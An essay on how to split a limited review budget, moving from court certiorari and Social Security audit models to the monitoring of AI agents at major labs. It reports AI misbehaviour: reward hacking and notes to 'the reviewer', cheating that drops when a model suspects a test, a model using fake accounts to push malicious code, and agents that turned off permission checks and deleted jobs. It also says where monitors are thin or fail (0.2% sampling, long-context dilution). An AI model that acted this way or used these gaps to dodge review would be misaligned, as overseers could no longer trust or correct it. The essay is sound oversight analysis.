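One way to use this is to run a monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and escalate a case if either run flags it. Of the three incidents, the run without the reasoning would have flagged the Mythos 5 incident, and the run with it would have flagged the other two. This would produce more false alarms, up to twice as many if the two runs rarely make the same mistakes. Also, the rise from 1% to 50% came from a transcript of a real break-in, and the run without the reasoning might flag a large share of legitimate exercises too.

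Some of the information a monitor needs is in neither the model's explanation nor its actions. Probing a machine for weaknesses looks the same whether the machine is part of the exercise or belongs to a stranger. In the Opus 4.7 incident, the fictional target had almost the same name as a real company, and the model treated the real company as part of the task. Anthropic now asks outside testers to state which targets are allowed, give the monitor that information, and watch network activity as well as the model's reasoning and actions.

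Given a list of permitted machines, even a very simple check could flag the first connection to a machine not on the list, without assessing the model's intent. This works for exercises because somebody can write the list beforehand. An agent doing varied office work may have good reasons to contact hundreds of outside systems that nobody anticipated, so monitoring it would still require judgment.

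## Whether the reviewed adapt to the selection rule

A check that catches most bad cases this year may catch few next year if the people under review learn what triggers it. This worries supporters of random selection, because a suspicion score is based on how people behaved before they knew about the score. Supporters of escalating by suspicion can answer that adapting takes knowledge and effort. Adaptation can also be what the reviewer wants, as when a taxpayer stops cheating for fear of an audit. It becomes a problem when appearing to behave better is an easier way to avoid escalation than actually behaving better.

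### A lower court that dislikes reversal

*Strategic Auditing in a Political Hierarchy* (Cameron, Segal and Songer, 2000) models this problem for courts that decide whether the prosecution may use evidence from a police search. Searches lie on a scale of intrusiveness. In its example, the lower court wants to exclude the evidence from any search above 0, while the higher court would exclude it only above 1. The disputed cases are the searches between 0 and 1.

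The lower court hears the witnesses and knows exactly where a search falls. The higher court sees the ruling and the facts that are easy to check, such as whether the police had a warrant or searched a home. It can learn the rest by reviewing the case, but it loses k if it does. Each court loses 1 if the final outcome is wrong by its own standard, and the lower court loses a further e if the higher court reverses it.

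In a disputed case, a lower court that admits the evidence loses 1 for certain, because it thinks that result is wrong. If it excludes the evidence, it loses nothing when the higher court stays away, and 1 + e when the higher court steps in. With a chance of review r, excluding costs r(1 + e) on average. The two choices are equally good when

r(1 + e) = 1, so r = 1 / (1 + e)

Cameron and colleagues set both k and e at 1/2, which makes r equal to 2/3. The lower court complies if the chance of review is above r and otherwise follows its own preferences. The more a court minds reversal (the higher e is), the lower the chance of review needed to make it comply. At e = 4, a 20% chance is enough, but a court that doesn't mind reversal at all complies only if review is certain.

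The higher court can't settle on either always or never reviewing exclusions. If it always reviewed them, the lower court would never exclude evidence in a disputed case, so every exclusion would be correct by the higher court's standard and the reviews would be wasted. If it never reviewed them, the lower court would exclude evidence in every disputed case. In the stable outcome, the lower court defies the higher court just often enough to make half of its exclusions wrong, which makes a review barely worth its cost of 1/2. The higher court reviews two-thirds of exclusions, which makes defiance barely worth the risk.

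This holds only for searches that look fairly mild. Facts the higher court can't see may make a search more or less intrusive than it looks, and the example assumes that this difference follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. For a search that looks like 0.69, the true value is about as likely to lie between 0 and 1 as above 1. Even if the lower court excluded the evidence in every disputed case, only about half of its exclusions would be wrong. Above 0.69, the share of wrong exclusions is even lower, so a review is never worthwhile and the higher court never holds one.

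| How intrusive the search looks | Disputed cases in which the lower court excludes | Exclusions reviewed | Disputed cases in which the exclusion stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46% | 67% | 15% |
| 0.3 | 64% | 67% | 21% |
| 0.6 | 90% | 67% | 30% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

When this lower court admits evidence, the higher court lets the ruling stand, however intrusive the search looks. The lower court excludes evidence more readily than the higher court, so the higher court would also admit whatever the lower court admits. Cameron and colleagues compare this to President Nixon's opening to China, which was convincing because Nixon was a known anti-communist. A reviewer who knows which way a lower tier leans can therefore skip rulings that go against that leaning and spend the time on the others.

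### The test on search cases

Cameron and colleagues tested these predictions on 273 search cases from the federal appeals courts that losing parties asked the Supreme Court to review between January 1972 and September 1986. The Court was conservative on criminal justice throughout, and almost certainly more so than most of the panels below it. The researchers scored each search from its publicly visible facts and estimated the leaning of the judge who wrote the opinion from biographical details, such as who appointed the judge and any past work as a prosecutor. Because the Court grants so few cases, they collected extra granted ones and gave them less weight.

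| Lower court's ruling | Estimated chance of review |
|---|---|
| Admitted the evidence | About 0, rising to 15% for the most intrusive searches |
| Excluded it, more liberal judge | About 50% |
| Excluded it, more conservative judge, milder search | About 50% |
| Excluded it, more conservative judge, more intrusive search | About 18% |

For comparison, the Court took 7% of all the search cases that came to it in those years. The pattern is close to the model's, apart from two small discrepancies that Cameron and colleagues try to explain. A few lower courts may have been more conservative than the Supreme Court, which would account for the 15%. Under the model, the 18% should have been zero, but some of the judges classed as conservative may have been liberal.

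The large gap between admitted and excluded evidence is statistically significant, but it may have another cause. When a federal court excludes evidence, the losing side is normally the government, whose petitions succeed unusually often anyway. The drop from 50% to 18% is harder to explain this way and is closer to what makes this model distinctive, but it falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

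Cameron and colleagues acknowledge that their measures of ideology and of the facts are crude, that they studied one area of law under one chief justice, and that the model ignores cases the Court takes in order to make new law. The test also covers only the higher court's behavior, so it supports the claim that the justices review cases as the model predicts, but not the claim that lower courts hold back because of that review.

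### How far the threat of review reaches

The Supreme Court now grants about 2% of petitions. A lower court that expected a 2% chance of review for every ruling would comply only if reversal hurt it 49 times as much as an outcome it thought wrong. The Court gets more compliance than that by concentrating its reviews on suspect rulings, but *Certiorari and Compliance in the Judicial Hierarchy* (Lax, 2003) uses a formal model to show that even a free choice of cases "only goes so far" in making lower courts comply.

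Lax also offers an explanation for why the rule of four survives. Five justices could abolish it, and it seems to weaken the majority by letting four justices force a hearing the other five don't want. In Lax's model, however, the rule increases the majority's power because it makes lower courts comply more. Plausibly, a lower court has more hearings to fear when four votes are enough to grant one, while the majority still decides how each hearing ends. Lax also finds that justices can gain by hiding their true preferences, since a lower court that is unsure what they will tolerate has reason to be careful. This is in tension with choosing cases by importance, which is supposed to make the legal rule clear to lower courts.

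In Cameron and colleagues' model, the lower court can't change how a case looks to the higher court. But real judges write the opinion that the justices and their clerks will read. Nielson and Stancil (2022) argue in *Gaming Certiorari* that judges can use this to make a ruling more or less attractive to review. A decision is harder to review, they note, if it contains little analysis, rests on the particular facts, or gives an alternative ground for the same result. If a ruling has two independent grounds, justices who reject one may still have to leave the outcome in place. A judge who expects the Supreme Court to agree can instead present the question as cleanly as possible, to give the Court a chance to change the law.

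In the model, an opinion that is harder to review has a higher k. Raising k from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the cutoff from 0.69 to about 0.33. The lower court's exclusion would then stand in every disputed case that looks like 0.4, up from 24% of them. A modest increase in the reviewer's work can therefore exempt a whole group of cases from review.

Reviews that take less work have the opposite effect. Nielson and Stancil suggest that this partly explains why the justices like summary reversals, in which they overturn a ruling based on the petition papers, without hearing argument. Halving k to 1/4 would raise the cutoff to about 1.5. For searches that look like 0.3, the lower court would exclude evidence in 21% of disputed cases instead of 64%. The higher court would still review two-thirds of exclusions, but it would hold a third fewer reviews because there would be fewer exclusions. One drawback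 of summary reversals is that the court decides the case without full briefing.

It is unclear how often judges do any of this. Nielson and Stancil describe the earlier literature as limited and largely anecdotal, and their own contribution is a model. A judge may write a short opinion because the case was easy, or add a second ground because it is correct. Nielson and Stancil see no perfect remedy, because the techniques that can discourage review also have real benefits.

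### The judges who approved too many claims

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) once applied a known, fixed threshold to its own judges. SSA pays benefits to people too disabled to work. If a state agency refuses a claim, the claimant can ask for a hearing before an SSA administrative law judge, and can appeal a further refusal to SSA's Appeals Council. Claimants don't appeal when they win, so for several years hardly any approvals were reviewed. In 1980 Congress told SSA to start reviewing judges' decisions on its own initiative. People called these Bellmon reviews, after the senator who proposed them.

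An SSA study had found that the council would have changed approvals more often when they came from judges with high approval rates. According to *Ass'n of Administrative Law Judges v. Heckler* (D.D.C. 1984), in October 1981 the agency therefore began reviewing every approval by judges who approved at least 70% of their claims. This covered 106 judges, about 13% of the total.

The approval rate was a real signal of error, but a judge could lower it without making fewer errors. A judge who decides 400 claims a year and approves 288, or 72%, could get below 70% by refusing nine more. The easiest nine to change are close calls, and the review did not check whether such refusals were right. It would also have left alone a judge who refused every claim.

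Judges on the list found it hard to get off. At first, a judge could get off only if the council objected to no more than 5% of their decisions for three months in a row. One SSA office had warned that this standard was unrealistic and "essentially arbitrary", and no judge ever got off the list by meeting it. In April 1982 the agency stopped choosing judges by their approval rates and began choosing them by how often the council acted to correct their decisions. This was a better measure, but by then judges had other reasons to think the agency wanted fewer approvals. For example, the official in charge had called a fall in the approval rate "good news".

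The judges' association sued in 1983, and one judge testified to practising "defensive adjudication". The court held that targeting judges with high approval rates was "of dubious legality". It found no evidence that any judge had knowingly given in to the pressure, but thought it common sense that the pressure may have changed the outcomes of some close cases. It dismissed the suit because the agency had already dropped the targeting.

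GAO's *Social Security's Bellmon Reviews* (1989) gives approval rates that fit the judges' account. The rates fell from 61.8% in fiscal year 1981 to 54.5% in 1983, began to rise when the targeting ended in 1984, and reached 63.5% in 1988. If the rate had stayed at its 1981 level, about 14,000 more people would have won their cases in 1983.

GAO could not say whether the reviews caused the fall, since the economy, the medical criteria and the law were all changing. The fall also seems too large to have come from the targeted judges alone. If they heard an average share of cases, their approval rates would have had to drop by about 56 percentage points to account for all of it. Either many judges who were not on the list also became stricter, perhaps to stay off it, or most of the fall had other causes.

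There is also some doubt whether the council's objections identified real errors. GAO followed 5,860 approvals that the agency reviewed in 1985, by then mostly chosen at random. The council reversed 231 of them. Of those claimants, 136 sued, and the courts upheld the council only 12 times. The claimants who sued probably had the stronger cases, so the council was not wrong as often as this suggests. Still, a judge who had learned to satisfy the council would not necessarily have decided more claims correctly.

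The agency now watches for judges with extremely low approval rates as well as extremely high ones, according to *Trump Administration Action Against Social Security Judges Threatens Fair Access to Benefits* by CBPP, a Washington think tank. This removes the one-sided pressure to refuse, though it may still push judges towards the average. From 2010 the agency also gave judges new training, decision tools and direct feedback on common errors. Approval rates at hearings fell by more than 20 percentage points around that time, but Hoynes, Maestas and Strand (2024) note that nobody knows how much of this, if any, was due to the agency's policy. With Congress's encouragement, the agency's inspector general looked again at what might explain the differences between judges, in the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judges with the Highest and Lowest Allowance Rates* (2025).

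### Why a fixed threshold fails

SSA also runs Supplemental Security Income, a benefit for people with less than $2,000 in countable assets. Someone with $2,500 has a reason to report $1,900. If the agency responded by checking every report between $1,800 and $2,000 and no others, that person could report $1,700. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, use this benefit to introduce a general model of the problem. In the model, an agency announces how likely it is to audit each possible report, and people then choose what to report. Anyone who lies picks the report that pays best after allowing for the risk:

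payment − chance of audit × penalty

Suppose a benefit pays $100, $200 or $300 a month depending on need, and the penalty for a false claim is twice the payment. Of 1,000 applicants, 500 deserve $100, 300 deserve $200 and 200 deserve $300. If the agency audits only the $300 claims, it does 200 audits. The 500 people who deserve $100 can then safely claim $200, and if they all do, the agency overpays by $50,000 a month.

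The agency does better if it makes every false claim equally unattractive. If it audits 25% of $200 claims and 33% of $300 claims, someone at the bottom gets $100 on average from either false claim, the same as from an honest one. Slightly higher rates make honesty the better choice for everyone. When everyone claims honestly, the agency needs about 142 audits, fewer than with the fixed threshold.

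The higher court in Cameron and colleagues' model also reviews at random, yet the lower court goes on defying it because the higher court, unlike the benefit agency, cannot commit itself. It reviews a case only if the review looks worthwhile, so some defiance has to remain. If it could promise to review slightly more than two-thirds of exclusions whatever happened, the lower court would give way in all the disputed cases the promise covered. For searches that look like 0.3, the higher court would then hold half as many reviews and its average loss would fall by two-thirds.

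*Audit Games* (2013) studies reviewers who can make such a promise. They publish their audit probabilities and the adversary responds. Publishing gives away nothing important, because the adversary still doesn't know which cases the lottery will pick. This is more robust than the IRS's practice of keeping its score secret, which fails once somebody works the score out. But the promise is hard to keep. In the benefit example, all 142 audits find honest people, so a manager who counts errors found per audit will want to stop the audits.

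Those audits also burden the people who get them. When SSA replaced its targeted reviews with a random sample, 91% of the 1985 approvals went through without objection. GAO reports that the review typically delayed these claimants' benefits by a month and cost those with lawyers about $120 each in extra fees. The agency also lost useful information. Because the targeting had been controversial, it dropped its plans to use the results to counsel individual judges, and by the time of GAO's report nobody was summarizing them. Even so, GAO estimated that the sample saved about $6.2 million in benefits and cost the agency about $2.4 million.

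Computer security teams have the further difficulty that they can't predict how many alarms they will get each day. *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018) explains that most alarms come from ordinary work. Would-be violators adjust to whatever order the auditors use. Suppose a team can investigate 300 alarms a day and always starts with the most serious type. If 300 serious alarms arrive, mostly false, nobody investigates the 1,000 minor ones, and an insider who sets off only minor alarms runs no risk. If the team instead reserves 50 investigations for minor alarms, it still covers 83% of the serious ones, and each minor alarm has a 5% chance of being investigated.

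*Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) describes how researchers moved in this direction. The first model of the problem assumed a strict order of priority, and a later one let the team cap its spending on each type of alarm. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) adds the constraint that a lottery can't assign auditors to targets they lack the expertise or authority to check. If only two people in an agency can judge medical evidence, the chance that a medical claim is audited depends on those two, however many other auditors the agency hires.

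These models assume that people know the audit probabilities and calculate their best response, which real people do imperfectly. The argument against a fixed threshold depends only on some people noticing where the threshold is and having an easy way to stay on the safe side of it.

### Training a model under a monitor

Training can adapt an AI model to a monitor even if the model has no information about the monitor. If a flag lowers the model's score in reinforcement learning, training strengthens behaviour that isn't flagged, which may be good behaviour or bad behaviour that the monitor misses. The number of flags falls in both cases, so the monitor's results alone can't show which has happened.

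Anthropic found a related problem in February 2026. A model in training had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also earning a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. The model was producing work that suited an inspector, like the judge who practised defensive adjudication. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the environments that had taught the model to do this.

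Later in 2026, Anthropic added a monitor to its higher-risk training environments, similar to the one that guards its hacking tests but modified to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. The announcement includes no figures on how well this works. Anthropic also discovered that several configuration errors had caused a fraction of its training runs to score a model's written reasoning. It tries hard to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its actual reasoning.

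An organization that trains on what its monitor finds may therefore correct the faults but make the monitor less trustworthy. Leaving the findings out of training keeps the monitor a better measure, but the organization then needs another way to fix the faults. The Board of Veterans' Appeals had a similar conflict between correcting errors and measuring them.

Even when the monitor is kept out of training, other parts of training can make a model's reasoning less informative. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) describes OpenAI's work on two warning signs: how well a model can solve problems without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control what it writes in that reasoning. Better basic training and some design changes improve the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase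 the second. Both are imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but together they suggest that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, sees the same trend. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

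### Models that suspect a test

A model can also behave differently because it thinks it is being tested. Models often recognise a test and remark on it, as Hsu and Arnesen note in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), a study from OpenAI. Suspicion alone may be harmless, and matters only if the model would have acted differently without it.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for simulated audits. In 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the model's internal state appeared to link awareness of being tested to a concrete choice, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. As cheema complains, the figures do not show whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

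A small experiment by another writer on the forum LessWrong suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task on which it was known to cheat. Adding a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, this comparison used a single environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

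In OpenAI's study, Hsu and Arnesen compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests, whereas models on their best behaviour would be expected to do better. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for did, and success rates moved substantially in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

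The two results may be compatible, because peralice's extra line hinted at the benchmark's purpose by mentioning that it measured behaviour. If so, a model's guess about what the examiner wants matters more than its belief that there is an examiner. The Social Security judges were in a similar position. They knew about the reviews, and the court was worried because they had reason to think the agency wanted fewer approvals.

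Test awareness also makes it hard to tell whether a model has improved. Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to accept malicious code, and when Anthropic and AISI studied the incident, newer Anthropic models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two disagree about whether the cause was better training or awareness of being tested. More tests of the same kind can't settle this if the newer models recognise those too. Comparing tests with real use, as OpenAI has started to do, is more promising, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test should behave worse in real use.

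## How an AI monitoring pipeline should divide its review budget

AI companies already face this choice with the agents their own staff use. These agents write code, run experiments and change internal systems, and they produce far more work than people can read.

### What companies do with their own agents

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) describes monitors that read transcripts after an agent has acted. One reads only what the model wrote, including its reasoning, while another also reads the prompt, which for an agent usually contains the session so far. How much they read depends on the type of traffic. The August figures below come from a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026).

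| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share read |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning from common agent tools | Output only | All |
| Other output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| High-impact actions by common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02% |

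A monitor that reads a quarter of actions has a 94% chance of reading at least one of the high-impact actions in a session where an agent takes ten. If it reads only 0.2% of actions, it has an 18% chance of reading anything from a session of 100 actions. According to ai.rud.is, the hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all happened in traffic sampled at 0.2%.

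In April, each monitor flagged about 1% of what it read. A second automated stage then filtered out common false alarms and summarised the most worrying cases, and researchers read about 50 runs a week.

The monitor that reads prompts did well on most of Anthropic's tests, catching at least 94% of attempts at a hidden side task and all five attacks that staff had staged. But a METR employee's best strategy got past it almost every time. Anthropic thinks its model is unlikely to find such a strategy unaided, partly because the model did not name the monitors' known weaknesses when asked to guess them.

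The second stage has had less testing. Anthropic mixed the five staged attacks into a day's traffic, and the second stage passed four of them on to people. With only five cases, its true recall could be from about 28% to over 99%. It also failed to pass on two real incidents in which the model accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, although the first stage had flagged both. Anthropic thinks this is probably because the second stage concentrates on catastrophic risks.

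*Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) describes a similar system at Google DeepMind, a prototype that has analysed a million coding tasks after the fact and escalates its findings to people. Most flags came from agents that misunderstood an instruction or were too eager to finish a task. The company measures coverage, recall and time to response, but the announcement gives no figures for them. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) reports that by July the company had also built monitors into agents that its staff use and was still improving their coverage.

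OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers that come before people respond: activation probes, a model that reviews the work, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current internal traffic. The audits matter because recorded incidents include only failures that somebody noticed.

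UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which summarises the *Loss of Oversight* report, says existing oversight techniques largely work on today's systems. But they depend on properties that may not last, such as models reasoning in readable text. Taylor and colleagues call this readable reasoning the most informative signal available to monitors, and say that watching actions alone provides minimal but insufficient oversight. The experts they interviewed disagreed about whether watching and blocking actions would be enough to prevent harm.

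UK AISI also warns that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track many of these properties. A company should therefore spend part of its review budget on measuring recall again, since a figure measured this spring may not hold next year.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its models could not successfully scheme against it. The reviewers object that the company assumed its human oversight was effective without showing that it was, and they doubt that human review capacity can grow as fast as AI output.

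### Dividing 500 readings

In the earlier example, agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, 100 of them harmful, and people can read 500. The first check flags 10,089 actions, and the second reduces these to 281, of which 81 are harmful. The division below sets aside some reviews for what each competing view recommends. The exact size of each share is a judgement, and a company should adjust it once it has a few months of results.

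| Use | Readings a day | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags that pass both checks, worst first | 300 | Catches the most harm per reading | Evidence |
| Random slice | 75 | Measures what the checks miss | Statistics |
| Irreversible, high-stakes actions | 50 | Later review would come too late | Reasoning and company practice |
| Second readings of flags that people dismissed | 35 | Finds readers' mistakes | Evidence of the problem, not of the remedy |
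| Alarms from users and models | 30 | They may know what a monitor can't see | A few incidents |
| Cases that would settle a rule | 10 | One answer applies to many actions | Analogy with courts |

Ranked flags get the largest share of the review budget because they yield the 77 or so harmful actions that people catch each day in that example. On roughly one day in eight, more than 300 flags will arrive, and people can leave the least suspicious ones until the next day.

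If people continued down the pile, the other 200 readings would come from the 9,808 flags that the second check dismissed, which include only nine harmful actions. Reading 200 of these flags at random would catch five or six harmful actions a month, compared with about 2,300 from the top of the pile. A company can therefore use the 200 readings for the other purposes and miss few extra harmful actions. Without the second check, the same readings would catch nearly two harmful actions a day, and diverting them would be much harder to justify.

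The company should list in advance the actions that need a person's approval however harmless they look. These might include publishing code outside the company, deleting data that has no backup, and changing who can access a model's weights. If the list produces more than 50 requests a day, the company can make some of the actions reversible, for example by keeping deleted data for a week. The approver should have no other task at the time, since Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands when reviewing commands in the middle of other work.

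Alarms get 30 readings because they can reveal harm in places the monitors don't cover. In an incident described on ai.rud.is, an Anthropic employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents with permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs on a computing cluster. People found out because the jobs were gone. If more than 30 alarms arrive, the second check can sort the users' complaints, but a person should see every attempt by a model to abort a task.

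Ten readings go to cases that would settle a rule. This share is small because removing false alarms saves little once the second check is in place. The best candidates are actions the monitor classified as dangerous but wrongly treated as permitted by the user. This mistake caused most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined. Conflicting verdicts from different monitors also suggest an open question. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes a similar search for government agencies, in which an AI auditor compares officials' decisions and sends inconsistent ones to people.

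### Reading dismissed flags again

A second person should read some of the flags that the first reader dismissed, because Anthropic's reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags on faulty training environments. If first readers recognise 95% of harmful actions, each day they wrongly dismiss about four and correctly dismiss 200 false alarms. A second reader who checks 35 of these 204 flags a day and makes no mistakes will find about 21 harmful actions a month. That is about 20 times as many as they would find by reading the same number of flags that the second check dismissed.

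The second readings also test the assumption that first readers recognise 95% of harmful actions. If they recognised only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, they would wrongly dismiss 70 a day. A careful second reader would then find about nine a day instead of fewer than one, and the company would know within days that its first readers were failing. But an equally careless second reader would find only about one a day, which would look almost normal. Second readers therefore need more time for each case and should be able to discuss it with a colleague.

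### Who should read the random slice

The first check leaves 989,911 actions a day unflagged, ten of them harmful. If people read 75 of these at random each day, they would read 2,250 in a month and expect to find

2,250 × 10 / 989,911 ≈ 0.02

harmful actions, or about one every four years. Human readers can't measure the first check's misses this way.

Suppose instead that a stronger automated reviewer reads 10,000 unflagged actions a day. It would read 300,000 in a month, including about three harmful ones on average. The second check already reads about 10,000 actions a day, so this workload is plausible, though a stronger model would cost more per reading. The random slice should therefore go to this reviewer first, and people should check what it finds.

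Each unflagged action has a one in 99 chance of selection, so if the reviewer finds three harmful actions in a month, the estimate is about 300 misses a month, or ten a day. The estimate is noisy, and in about one month in 20 the reviewer would find none even if nothing had changed. A large change would still be detectable. If the first check began to miss 40 harmful actions a day, the reviewer would find an average of 12 a month. A company that investigated whenever the reviewer found eight or more would notice this in about nine months out of ten, and would have a false alarm about once in 80 months.

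The stronger reviewer could also review 1,000 of the flags that the second check dismissed. These would include about 28 harmful actions a month, nine times as many as in the daily readings of 10,000 unflagged actions. Reviewing dismissed flags would therefore catch more harm, but it can't show what the first check misses.

All this works only if the reviewer raises few false alarms. If it wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless actions, people will have about 56 of its findings to read each day, which is within their budget of 75. At 1%, they would have about 111. The reviewer should therefore spend longer checking its flags before sending them to people.

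The remaining 19 or so readings could go to planted cases, known harmful actions that the company mixes into people's queues without telling them. A week of these would be enough to tell apart readers who recognise 95% of them and readers who recognise 14%. The company should plant cases in the automated reviewer's queue too, because the estimate from the slice includes only the harm that reviewer can recognise. If it overlooks half of the harmful actions the first check missed, the estimate will be five a day instead of ten. UK AISI has a similar problem when it monitors for cheating, so it tests its monitor on examples that people found by hand and treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds.

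Planted cases cover only the problems someone thought to include, so the automated reviewer should also differ from the first check as much as possible. It could come from another developer, or it could review actions without seeing the agent's reasoning, an approach that helped Anthropic's monitor with the Mythos 5 incident.

As in the three-band example, the sampling rate can be higher for hacking tests and lower for routine document editing, as long as every type of traffic has some chance of being sampled.

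### Blocking now or reviewing later

A monitor that blocks an action can prevent harm, but it also stops harmless work. Let p be the chance that a flagged action is harmful, H the harm it would do before a later review could stop or undo it, and C the cost of wrongly blocking a harmless action. Blocking is worthwhile if

p × H > (1 − p) × C

After the first check, there are 111 harmless flags for every harmful one, so blocking is worthwhile only if H is more than 111 times C. After the second check, the ratio falls to about 2.5, so H has to be only about 2.5 times C. For most actions, the pipeline should therefore wait for the second check's result before blocking. Blocking on the first flag makes sense only for actions that could do extreme damage.

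H is small for a change that someone can reverse tomorrow, so later review is enough. Shah and Flynn make the same distinction, with delayed review for low-risk, reversible actions and real-time blocking for particularly dangerous ones, such as major cyberattacks. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest tests and added real-time monitoring after agents in its hacking tests acted against real people.

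Anthropic has an argument for later review. Suppose a model has many good opportunities for sabotage and decides independently each time whether to attack. Whatever its rate of attack, the chance that it attacks exactly once is at most about 37%. Otherwise it attacks never or at least twice, and repeated attacks give reviewers more chances to notice. The argument doesn't help if one attack does permanent damage or lets the model prevent later detection. It is also weaker if the model's decisions aren't independent, for example because it waits for a single ideal opportunity.

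### Single actions or whole sessions

Some harm is visible only across many actions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists signals that emerge only in aggregate as one of the difficulties of monitoring.

 ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic has seen attackers use stolen accounts against the accounts' owners, and that it caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests.

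But a monitor that reads a long session all at once can miss the harmful part. On 20 difficult test transcripts, Anthropic's monitor caught 87%. When researchers put 200,000 tokens of harmless work before the harmful part, it caught 63%, and when they added another 200,000 after it, the monitor caught 32%. The last test is less like normal use, because Anthropic runs the monitor many times during a session.

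Flagging every session that contains a flagged action doesn't work either. With a false-positive rate of 1% per action and independent errors, 63% of harmless 100-action sessions would contain at least one false alarm.

These results support scoring each action together with recent context, then having the second check read a summary of the whole session. The summary should list every flagged action, so that several mildly suspicious actions can together trigger an escalation. The evidence for scoring at short intervals is fairly direct, but the best way to combine the scores is still a guess.

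### What to publish and who may change it

Anthropic published its sampling rates but withheld its monitors' specific weaknesses to keep them out of search results and future training data. It admits that its defences rely significantly on secrecy. These defences would be less effective against a model deliberately trained with instructions for getting around them.

A company can reasonably publish which kinds of action it reviews and the minimum chance of review for each, while keeping its monitors' prompts and known weaknesses secret. As with the published audit lotteries, an agent that knows the odds still can't tell which actions will be read. But a future model could learn from a published rate of 0.2% where monitoring is thin. A company that would be uncomfortable publishing a rate should probably raise it. None of the audit models was tested on AI agents, so this advice relies on an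 analogy with people who cheat on benefits or taxes.

Mistakes in settings may be a more immediate danger than agents that exploit them. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's blocking filters for biological weapons were off for all traffic from the contractors who rate its models' answers, which amounted to 133 million chats, according to The Next Web. The same setting also turned off the record of what the filters would have flagged, according to ai.rud.is, so nothing reached reviewers.

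Blocking and logging should therefore always have separate switches. The company should also set an alert for when a monitor suddenly stops flagging traffic, because a monitor that normally flags 1% of traffic is almost certainly broken if it flags nothing in a day.

Changes to thresholds need approval from someone outside the team whose work the monitor slows down. Anthropic already requires a second employee to approve access to model weights, and it could apply the same rule here. Before any change takes effect, the company should rerun the monitor on a fixed set of known harmful cases. In April, Anthropic was regularly updating its second-stage filters without measuring the effect on recall.

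Agents should not be able to approve these changes. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case point out that if AI systems help write the monitors and logging systems that later oversee AI, oversight stops being an independent safeguard. Banning agents from writing any monitoring code may be impractical now, but people can still approve each change and keep the test cases where agents can't edit them.

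### When one miss should reopen old records

Anthropic found its break-ins only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objected that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested the company's own systems would ever have found the break-ins. A company can avoid depending on a competitor's disclosure by deciding beforehand which discoveries will start a search.

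The company should start a broad search after any severe miss, however it learned of the miss. It should also start one if the random slice turns up eight or more misses in a month, or after a single miss of a kind the monitors were never built to recognise. For an ordinary miss found in the slice, a narrow search for similar actions is enough, although that miss represents about 99 others that may not resemble it.

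The search has to be narrow because a month of unflagged traffic contains about 30 million actions. If a simple filter kept 2% of them, as in Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts, the stronger reviewer would need 60 days to read the actions it kept at its usual pace. If the filter kept 0.1%, the reviewer would need three days.

Reviewers can search past activity only if records of it were kept. After Anthropic discovered that its contractor filters had been off, it ran a newer classifier over the transcripts it had kept. The classifier flagged 62 that were not part of deliberate testing, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. Anthropic had no monitoring record for the agent that deleted the cluster jobs. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but can't confirm this.

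### Where the comparison with courts fails

Courts learn from disagreement among judges. Suppose 100 judges apply a new rule and each has an independent 10% chance of misreading it. About ten will get it wrong, and their rulings will conflict with those of the other 90, so the Supreme Court can see that the question needs an answer. If copies of one model handle all the cases and the model misreads the rule, every copy may make the same mistake and no conflict will appear. Waiting for lower courts to develop different answers can help the justices, but in this case it would only repeat the error.

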